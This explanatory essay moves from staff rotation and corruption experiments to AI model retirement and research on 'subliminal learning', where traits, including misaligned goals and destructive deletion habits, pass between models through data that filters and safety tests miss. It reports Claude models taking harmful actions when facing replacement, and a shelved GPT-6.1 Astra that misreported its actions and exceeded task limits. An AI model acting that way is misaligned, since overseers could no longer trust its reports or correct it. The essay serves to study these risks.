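Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested rotation at the University of Bonn with students who played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds. In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of two talers. If she accepted, she received three times the sum, and both players ran a 0.3 per cent risk of losing everything they had earned. She then chose between an honest decision, worth 36 talers to each of them, and a corrupt one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to her. A corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other people in the session three talers, so together they lost more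 than the pair could gain.

Suppose that the firm pays six talers. The official now has 18 extra, and she ends the round with 54 if she decides honestly or 48 if she returns the favour. Cheating the firm gains her six. In a fixed pair, however, it may cost her 12 in every later round, the difference between 48 with a bribe and 36 without one. If she meets a different firm each time, that loss disappears and she does best to keep the money and decide honestly. The firm's odds worsen too. It ends with 48 talers if she returns the favour and 28 if she does not, against 36 if it offers nothing, so a bribe pays only if she is more than 40 per cent likely to co-operate:

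48q + 28(1 − q) > 36

Abbink matched players at random in every round and compared them with players from an earlier experiment who had kept the same partner throughout. Random matching cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3 per cent of rounds instead of 43.3 per cent.

Later experiments had broadly similar results, though rotation did not always deter firms from offering bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating any bribe they took. Under rotation, just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players acting as officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when they dealt with strangers,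 and the German firms, apparently expecting this, offered less.

Abbink's random matching in every round is much harsher than any real posting. An official may deal with the same firm for years and can introduce it to her successor before she leaves. Abbink also left out the cost of retraining staff. The new official in his game never saw what the last one had decided, so the experiment tests only the loss of future dealings and not the effect of inspection by a successor.

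Germany's federal government adopted rotation in a directive of June 1998. Under the directive's later form, ministry staff in posts especially exposed to corruption should not normally stay longer than five years, and managers must record their reasons for any exception. The effect of such a rule is very hard to measure because, as Abbink points out, nobody has reliable figures for corruption before and after it, and governments tend to adopt one just after a scandal, when everyone is already being more careful.

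Many customs services also move officials between offices at regular intervals. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30 per cent or more of their customs revenue to corruption, so even a modest reduction would be worth having. But rotation can also cause corruption. Robert Wade described in 1982 how irrigation engineers in south India were usually transferred every couple of years, which allowed politicians and superiors to sell them the most lucrative posts. The engineers then had to recover the money from farmers and contractors before their next transfer, an extreme case of the last-term problem.

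### Loan officers who expect a successor

A bank's loan officer recommends loans and then reports on how the borrowers are doing. If a company she backed gets into trouble, an accurate report makes her earlier advice look bad. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied this conflict at a multinational bank in Argentina, using records for 100 officers and 1,248 companies. The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. Of the pairings that reached their 34th month, 58 per cent ended within the next three months, so officers could anticipate a handover.

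Every month the officer gave each client a risk rating. A client in default had to be rated 4 or 5, and the officer rated everyone else from 1, the safest, to 3. At the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after allowing for the ratings other banks gave the same companies. A year later, shortly before a handover, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The bank's computer also scored each client from its accounts and repayment history, and those scores showed no such pattern, so the change probably came from what officers chose to report.

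The ratings improved just as much among officers who ended up keeping their clients. This is the best evidence that people change their behaviour because they expect to be replaced, whether or not they are. The officers were probably protecting their careers. Those who downgraded a client in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer companies. A new officer who downgraded a client in her first six months suffered no harm, since nobody blamed her for the loan. Her predecessor, however, lost two to four times as much as an officer who reported the problem herself.

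Suppose that an officer has found a problem that will not go away. Reporting it has a certain cost to her career, and exposure by a successor costs m times as much. If her chance of a handover is 58 per cent, and a successor would find the problem with probability d, she does better to report it when

0.58 × d × m > 1

When m is 3, she should report if a successor would have at least a 57 per cent chance of finding it. In her second year, the chance of a handover in any given month is less than 5 per cent, and the company may recover before anyone looks, so she has good reason to wait.

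Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations had already settled. It made the other officers' ratings more honest only temporarily. A new officer's ratings were informative at first but got worse as the officer came to share responsibility for the loans, so the bank learned very little from its ratings for a long stretch in the middle of each cycle. Hertzberg and his co-authors could not determine whether a shorter cycle would have been better, because the bank had only one rotation rule.

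Rotation can also reduce staff effort. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that if a loan depends on impressions that nobody else can check, the bank cannot tell whether the officer who made it or the one who inherited it is to blame when it fails, so both can neglect it. The Argentine officers also relied on impressions, but the bank could later compare their ratings with what borrowers repaid.

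### Compulsory holidays

Banks use a much shorter version of rotation to catch fraud. American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, with a colleague doing the work. Many frauds need daily attention. A cashier who has stolen one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, then cover that with a third's, and this stops working as soon as somebody else opens the mail.

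Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale 4.9 billion euros in 2008, took only a few days off in 2007. He later told investigators that a trader who takes no holiday does not want to leave his book to anyone else. A refusal to take leave can therefore alert a bank before anyone else checks the trader's positions. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has found in its surveys that organisations with compulsory holidays or job rotation lose less to fraud, although those organisations probably have better controls in general.

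### When a successor finds the problem

The successor has to gain, or at least not lose, by reporting what she finds. The new loan officers in Argentina could report freely because they had not made the loans. A partner who has shadowed her predecessor for months, at a firm that hopes to keep the client, is less free to do so. Even a departing firm may still want something from the company. A senior official at one of the four largest audit firms told the Financial Express that large firms in India often depend on advisory work from clients they used to audit (*Govt plans to restrict auditors from offering non-audit services*). A 2026 bill would ban such work for three years. In MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, the original system inspects its successors instead, so any fault it had from the start would pass inspection.

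A successor also needs her predecessor's records. Arthur Andersen's staff destroyed documents from the Enron audit, and a new auditor could have learned little from what was left. The European Union requires a departing firm to give its replacement access to its earlier reports to the client's audit committee, and be able to prove to the regulator that it did so. But files written by the person under inspection can mislead. The Argentine bank's computer scores and the other banks' ratings were useful partly because the loan officer had no influence over them.

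The interval matters as well. If a problem begins at a random moment, handovers come every T years, and each successor finds it with probability d, the average wait before someone does is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

With handovers every three years and an even chance of detection at each one, detection takes four and a half years on average. A yearly holiday gives the same average if the stand-in has only a one in five chance of noticing. A new audit firm every ten years, again with an even chance, takes 15 years. A new partner from the same firm every five years takes 17 and a half if her chance is one in four, so a less frequent but more independent check can detect problems slightly sooner. Short intervals also reduce expertise. If Hatfield is right about how long a new partner takes to learn a client, one who must leave after five years spends about half of that time catching up, and may meanwhile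 miss the problems that rotation is meant to reveal.

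## What ends when an AI model is retired

European law limits how long an audit firm may keep a client, whereas AI developers publish minimum periods for keeping a model in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a date for each current model before which the company does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. Anthropic also promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a latest retirement date. OpenAI exempts safety and compliance problems from its usual notice periods, so it could still act quickly if it found that a model had a harmful goal.

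### Months in service

The table shows nine models' time in the API. The starting months come from the dates in the version names, which are sometimes a few days before the public release. Claude 2 has no date in its name, so its row starts from its July 2023 release.

| Model | Developer | Version dated | Leaves the API | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
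| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
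| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

Anthropic has been retiring its models sooner. Its six versions dated 2024 served for about 18 months on average. Five of those dated 2025 have retired or have a retirement date, after 12 to 14 months of service. This comparison slightly exaggerates the change because it omits Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which date from late 2025 and were still in service in mid-November 2026. The first estimate of company lifespans by Daepp and colleagues was too short because it also left out survivors.

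How long a model stays in service also depends on where people use it. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, after four months, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but other companies' software can keep using it for another year. ChatGPT moved users' conversations to newer models, which continue from text that the old model wrote. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they run, so a model may still be available from Amazon after Anthropic has retired it.

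Even the longest period of service in the table is much shorter than the half-life of listed American companies, which is nearly twelve years. But the dates show only when a developer stops running a model for customers. The model's files, related models and people who admire it can all remain after that.

### Weights kept in storage

Anthropic retires models mainly to free up computers. The cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number, because each one needs machines ready to answer requests. Storing an unused model's weights costs far less. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released to the public, and of any later model with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

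Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models. Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and a milder form of retirement may make this less likely.

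The blogger thezvi called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, welcomes the precedent but argues that keeping weights does less direct good than it first seems. A stored file may preserve something of value, but nothing good or bad happens to it until someone runs it.

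A harmful goal also persists if the retired model is stored. Someone with access could start the model again, either because they want what it does or because they never learned what was wrong with it. But storage also helps against lasting misalignment, because investigators who find a fault in a new model can run its predecessors to find out when the fault began. A developer that had deleted those models would lack this evidence, much as a new auditor at Enron would have lacked the files that Arthur Andersen's staff destroyed.

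Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic failed, the weights would be among its easiest assets to sell. A buyer would receive all of a model's habits in one file, whereas Barclays could not list Lehman's habits in a contract when it bought part of that firm.

Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chat product and to API customers who ask. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers loved the model, and that it was the company's most aligned model when it came out. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

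Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it states about how the company should develop later models. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a model, and Anthropic acted on both. Claude Opus 3's answers included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, whose essays staff review and post. Granting these harmless requests gives a retired model a small influence on what its developer does next. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers may depend on the context and on the model's trust in the company, and it does not commit to acting on them.

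### Models built on the same base

Developers rarely train each product from scratch. Pretraining, the expensive first stage, produces a base model. The developer can then put copies of it through different post-training and sell them as separate products. Retiring one leaves the others running. For example, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the voice and image features stayed, although each uses what the company describes as a "similar base model".

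Whether retiring a product eliminates an unwanted goal depends on when in training the goal arose. If it came from the ratings and rewards used in post-training, the other products may never have had it. If it came from the pretraining text, they may all have it, and retiring one does little to eliminate it.

Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down these versions on the same day as the base model. This is one of the few cases where a single decision by the developer ends a whole family of models.

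A base model can survive even when the finished model never goes on sale, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release this successor to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It dropped the release in late September because in tests the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did, and it exceeded the limits of its tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

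According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI expects to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for new models in the GPT-6 series, and to study why the problems arose. These plans are less certain than the cancellation, which OpenAI confirmed. Jain's published remarks cover the release but not the later use of the weights.

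The word "base" is also ambiguous, since it could mean either the pretrained model or the finished GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI goes back to the pretrained model and repeats the later training with better rewards, the deceptive reports may disappear, since they probably came from that training. If it continues from the finished model, the new models will start with the fault and further training will have to remove it. By mid-November OpenAI was recommending a model called GPT-6.1 Sol to customers who still used GPT-5, but it is unclear from the matching version number whether Sol shares any weights with the shelved Astra.

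In remarks to CNBC, reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also distinguished work inside the company from models sent to users, for whom the bar is "extremely high". A model that fails the test for release could therefore stay in use at its developer, where it may help build the next one.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. Such open-weight models have no effective retirement date. The developer can stop supporting a model, delete its own copy and release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's computers.

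Those copies also spread from one site to another. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, experimented with models from Alibaba, Google and the French company Mistral, and used one from Meta to grade the answers. Only the Mistral model came from its developer's own page. The other three were copies that Unsloth, which makes software for training models, had put online. The experiment could have gone ahead even if Alibaba, Google and Meta had deleted their own files.

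A goal in an open-weight model can therefore persist after the developer wants to end it, and even after the developer is gone. In practice, its influence usually shrinks. The models in that experiment can run on one good graphics card, but the largest open-weight models need expensive machines, and most users switch when something better appears. An old model is most likely to remain in use inside a product whose maker never has a reason to look at it again. OpenAI's customers receive a notice when a model is retired and have to test a replacement, but a firm that runs its own copy gets no such notice.

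Anyone can inspect an open-weight model as long as copies exist, so an outsider may find a fault that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

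GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six months after OpenAI reversed an earlier decision to remove it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. In February OpenAI also closed the API version that followed the model used in ChatGPT, but it kept the dated versions available.

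OpenAI justified the decision by pointing out that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates the model's following, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, and it was no longer the default. If one user in twenty subscribes and the 0.1 per cent refers to all users, then 2 per cent of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day, which is still a small minority.

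The protest took place online under the hashtag #keep4o, and several studies have examined it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13 per cent a practical dependence on it, including 6 per cent that expressed both. Some of the users who depended on GPT-4o had built their work around it and lost access without warning. Paying customers also complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose.

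A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly 15 per cent were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness. Another 11 per cent were about collective action, and 10 per cent about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. So a good part of the movement was organised politics, like the support a threatened government agency might hope for from the people it serves. Both studies count posts by people who chose to speak out, so they cannot show how common these feelings were among GPT-4o's users.

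*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit community of people with AI companions, where members described the change to GPT-5 in the language of bereavement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes further and suggests reading the whole protest against the change as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement about the new model's abilities. That seems too broad, since some people had lost a working tool.

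### Whether attached users protect a model

The protesters won GPT-4o six more months, which is more than the staff of many failing firms achieve. They could not save it for longer because their only leverage over OpenAI was their subscriptions and the bad publicity. American agencies created by Congress are better protected, since a president cannot close them without Congress.

The protest had more effect on the next models. OpenAI said the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company then cited these improvements, which preserved part of what users had liked about GPT-4o, as a reason to retire it.

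Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were making their own substitutes before the February deadline. For Anthropic's models, the company's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* recommends asking the new model to read favourite conversations with the old one and write instructions for itself based on them. This can carry over a manner of speaking without any training, though a few pages of instructions will capture much less than the weights did.

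Users may fight to keep a model because of a trait that harms them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, thought OpenAI's training had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He took the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem, arguing that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is a plausible account of some users, but people also campaign to keep good teachers and useful bus routes, so the campaign alone is not enough to tell whether users were defending a harmful trait or a useful one.

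Under the definition of misalignment used so far, it matters whether GPT-4o's users would still have endorsed its flattery if they had understood its effects on them. Many would probably have said they would, and some of them would have been right.

User loyalty is selective. Users would not protest the retirement of a shopping assistant once they knew it had hidden the cheap options. But they do defend faults they enjoy, and a developer that earns money from their enjoyment has little reason to overrule them. Claude Opus 3 was a better case, because Anthropic admired the same qualities that the model's fans did.

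### What outside researchers lose

People outside the company can lose almost all access to a retired model. In 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on whether a model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Their main tests fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When van der Weijden and colleagues tried to repeat the work, the code still ran with few changes, but they could not fine-tune GPT-4.1 because OpenAI was closing the service. They therefore repeated only one of the original tests, in which a small open-weight model picked up another's favourite animal, and added new tests, also on open-weight models.

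This weakened their conclusions. The effect appeared in two of their three models and hardly at all in the third. They accept that any difference from the original results might reflect the change of model rather than a flaw in the first experiment.

OpenAI had not retired GPT-4.1 itself, but it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and cut off inactive ones in July. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. A laboratory with an active account could perhaps still have repeated the experiment, but newcomers, who make the best independent checkers, were shut out first.

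OpenAI will remove GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. Every version that customers fine-tuned from it will stop working then too, including any left from the original experiment. Outsiders will have only the published results and whatever text they saved. OpenAI will still be able to run GPT-4.1 if it has kept the weights, and to train on the model's outputs if it has kept those.

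## What one model passes to the next through training

Training on a retired model's saved text is one of at least five ways in which a trait can pass from an old model to a new one:

- The old model writes training data, as o3 did for GPT-5. This can also happen by accident, because developers collect web pages and models wrote some of them.
- The old model grades the new model's answers.
- Both models start from the same pretrained base.
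- The old model does some of the research, such as choosing data or writing training code.
- The pretraining text describes how AI systems behave, and the new model picks up similar behaviour.

A model may also leave notes for its own later runs, but that involves no training.

Researchers have studied transfer through model-written data the most. Some traits pass by imitation. A model trained on flattering conversations will learn to flatter, and a developer who spots the flattery can remove those conversations. Traits are much harder to stop when nobody can see them in the data.

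### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this hidden kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning*. *Nature* later published their experiment as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

They first gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, either by training it further or through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. They then asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out badly formatted answers, 23 to 38 per cent of the total, and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal.

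They also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the trait, to measure how much training on thousands of lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to owls.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that when a teacher model preferred owls, its student models named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent in the comparison. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Most worryingly, a teacher could pass on broadly misaligned behaviour through numbers alone.

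A stricter filter would probably not have helped, because the lists contained no words to remove. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment and trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from the control lists, but it did barely better than guessing.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its answer to a number question is *a* + 2*b*, its liking for owls is *a*, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, which also moves its number answer from 0 to 1. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains only on the teacher's number answer. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so one small step might raise *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.2. The student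 now likes owls slightly more, although its training data never mentioned them. In a different model, liking for owls might depend on a weight that doesn't affect the number answer, or might fall as *a* rises, so training on the same numbers would leave that liking unchanged or reduce it.

Cloud and his co-authors proved a general version of this. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then shift by roughly Jd. A small training step of size η towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

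d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which cannot be negative, whatever the training data are about. The proof guarantees only that one small step does not take the student away from the teacher. It does not show how far the student will move towards the teacher, and real training takes many steps.

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues do not know exactly how the data carry the trait, and they tested simple traits such as favourite animals and trees. Their experiments also stopped after one generation.

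### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained a copy on 90 short exchanges in which every answer named the owl. This teacher then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, used it to produce new lists for training the next fresh copy, and so on. Only the teacher's training data mentioned owls.

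Every model in three such chains answered 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6 per cent after one generation and to 21.1 per cent, or 38 of 180 answers, at the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The largest loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from talk about owls to numbers. After that the trait faded more and more slowly. Each generation kept about 86 per cent of the previous one's rate up to the fifth generation, and about 93 per cent from the fifth to the tenth. At 93 per cent, the trait would take between nine and ten generations to halve. The false estimates in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment faded within about five generations.

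Vo and his co-authors cannot tell whether the trait would eventually disappear. A curve that levels off at about 23 per cent fits their results slightly better than one that falls steadily to zero, but ten data points from partly selected chains are too few to settle the question.

The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded how the teachers' activations differed from the original model's on questions about animals, and measured how far each student had moved in the same direction. To keep the test fair, they calculated the direction for each chain from the teachers of the other two. In one of the later layers, the tenth generation had still moved 57.5 per cent as far as its teacher, although it mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

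This internal measure fell by only about 7 per cent with each doubling of the number of generations. If that trend continued, it would still be at 45 per cent of the teacher's level after 100 generations, though this extrapolates far beyond ten generations.

A safety test can miss a trait that persists inside a model without showing in its answers. Every student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt in place. When Vo and his co-authors removed the prompt, the tenth generation did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, yet its activations still pointed in the owl direction on every question. The researchers then added the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the activations of an untouched copy, which mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, even without the prompt. A developer who had tested the students only without the default prompt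 would have concluded that the trait was gone.

### How far the owl result reaches

The chains of owl-loving models show what can happen, but they were not typical even of their own experiment. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers by the same recipe, and all eight mentioned owls every time. The share of number lists that the filter kept ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent across teachers, because some tended to answer in words. The researchers chose two of the three teachers in the main chains because the filter kept most of their lists.

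Another chain started from the teacher with the lowest share, which left only 444 usable lists, and the trait was not passed on. The shortage of data probably explains much of this. When a successful teacher's data was cut to 444 lists, its students mentioned owls in 3.9 per cent of answers, down from 36.7 per cent. The original model mentioned them in 2.5 per cent of answers to the same questions. The figures for ten generations therefore describe chains in which the trait survived the first step, and a randomly chosen teacher might well have failed to pass it on.

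The experiment also used a small model and a strong but harmless trait. Each student trained only on its predecessor's lists, whereas developers mix data from many sources, and nobody has tested whether the trait would survive such mixing over several generations. Every generation started from the same original model, which is the condition that favours transfer. A developer that pretrains a new base model from scratch would remove that condition.

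Starting each round from the original model may also have limited the trait. A model that kept training on its own outputs might strengthen a trait instead of losing it, but the experiment could not show this. The closest earlier work, by Roe and others, also returned to the original model for each round. Vo and his co-authors report that seven traits in that work faded or held steady, and that in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

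### Whether the effect depends on a cheap training method

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. If one layer's weights form a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning can change all 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, and adds their product to the original, so it adjusts only 64,000 numbers.

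In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on the size of this add-on. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for owls at rank 64. Transfer weakened above and below those sizes and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They think an add-on of the right size matches the teacher's numbers through a change that also happens to affect the model's answers about animals.

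The researchers also confirmed that the system prompt matters. Student models of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the training prompt, but in at most 13.1 per cent when there was no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. Switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

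If Nief and his co-authors are right, a developer that trains all of a model's weights runs little risk of passing on traits through lists of numbers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that subliminal learning plays a large part in passing goals between major models. Distillation could still pass on goals, because plain imitation works whichever weights the developer trains. LoRA is also in common use. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. Vo and his co-authors point out that another group, which found reliable transfer only with low-rank training, treated this as part of how the effect works, not as a sign that it is spurious.

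The effect also varies widely between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues extended the animal test to politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, against 0.06 per cent for the control student. Yet Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Sequences of chess moves also carried traits, though generally less well than numbers. Only Mistral's model picked up hardly any traits, and its developer may have done something differently that others could copy.

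Another possibility is that the data carry the trait and some students fail to pick it up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested this by searching the data for the teacher's instructions. Suppose that a teacher wrote its lists under the system prompt s*, and that someone tries to predict the lists by giving an untouched copy of the model some other prompt s. The average error is

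error(s) = H + D(s*, s)

where H is the randomness that no prompt can remove, and D measures how differently the model writes under the two prompts. D is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other one. So a perfect search for the prompt that best predicts the data would find the teacher's instructions.

Their search produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data from which students had learned nothing visible. They then changed how the students trained, either by adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by training only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. Both changes strengthened the transfer and produced it in models that had shown none.

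A student without the trait is therefore poor evidence that the data are clean. Hu and his co-authors also developed a way to inspect data before training. The method worked less reliably when they gave the teacher the trait by altering its activations instead of prompting it. A goal that a model acquired by accident in training would not come from a prompt either, so the method might miss the cases developers most want to find.

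Traits can pass between different models, but usually more weakly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found much less transfer across models than within one. Vo and Hu and their co-authors report that other researchers have passed traits between models through ordinary language or a broad range of questions instead of numbers. This fits the toy model above, because two companies' models may treat the same number differently but have to interpret English sentences in mostly the same way. Inheritance through hidden signals is therefore probably strongest within one developer's line of models.

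### Passing on unsafe behaviour

Several groups have tested traits more harmful than a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete things, using 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that used a deletion tool or a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "purge", and trained a student model on the rest.

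The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete the item or do something reversible. It chose the destructive action first in an average of 35.5 per cent of trials, against 1.2 per cent for the original model. The rate varied widely across three runs with different random seeds, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent.

Part of the rise came from the teacher's planning style rather than a preference for deletion. The teacher wrote very short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style acts before it investigates. To measure this effect, Dang and his co-authors trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by something reversible. Its student still chose a destructive action in 6.9 per cent of trials, which leaves about 29 percentage points for the trait itself. In a second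 environment, where the model could look things up first and its actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of the biased student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control student and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

The student mostly complied when a task explicitly forbade deletion. Its default behavior had changed, which is a less serious fault than ignoring instructions but harder to notice, because people rarely think to forbid everything they do not want.

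The researchers asked a second language model to look for any hint of destruction in the filtered plans. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students still picked up the bias. Dang and his co-authors suspect that the original filter itself may carry information. It threw out between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks were a skewed selection, and checking plans one by one cannot reveal the skew. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the data from larger models and the bias still passed to their students.

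Liu and his co-authors offer a more general reason why checking individual examples fails. The signal is too weak to see in one example and builds up over thousands. They scored each list of numbers by how much more likely the teacher's hidden instruction made it. The score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far the list would move a student in a single training step. Over 200 steps, groups of lists with higher scores moved the student much further, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85.

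They used this finding to design a defence that penalises the student during training if it drifts too far in the direction of the trait. The defence cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55 per cent to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But the developer has to know which trait to guard against, so it would do little against a goal that nobody suspects.

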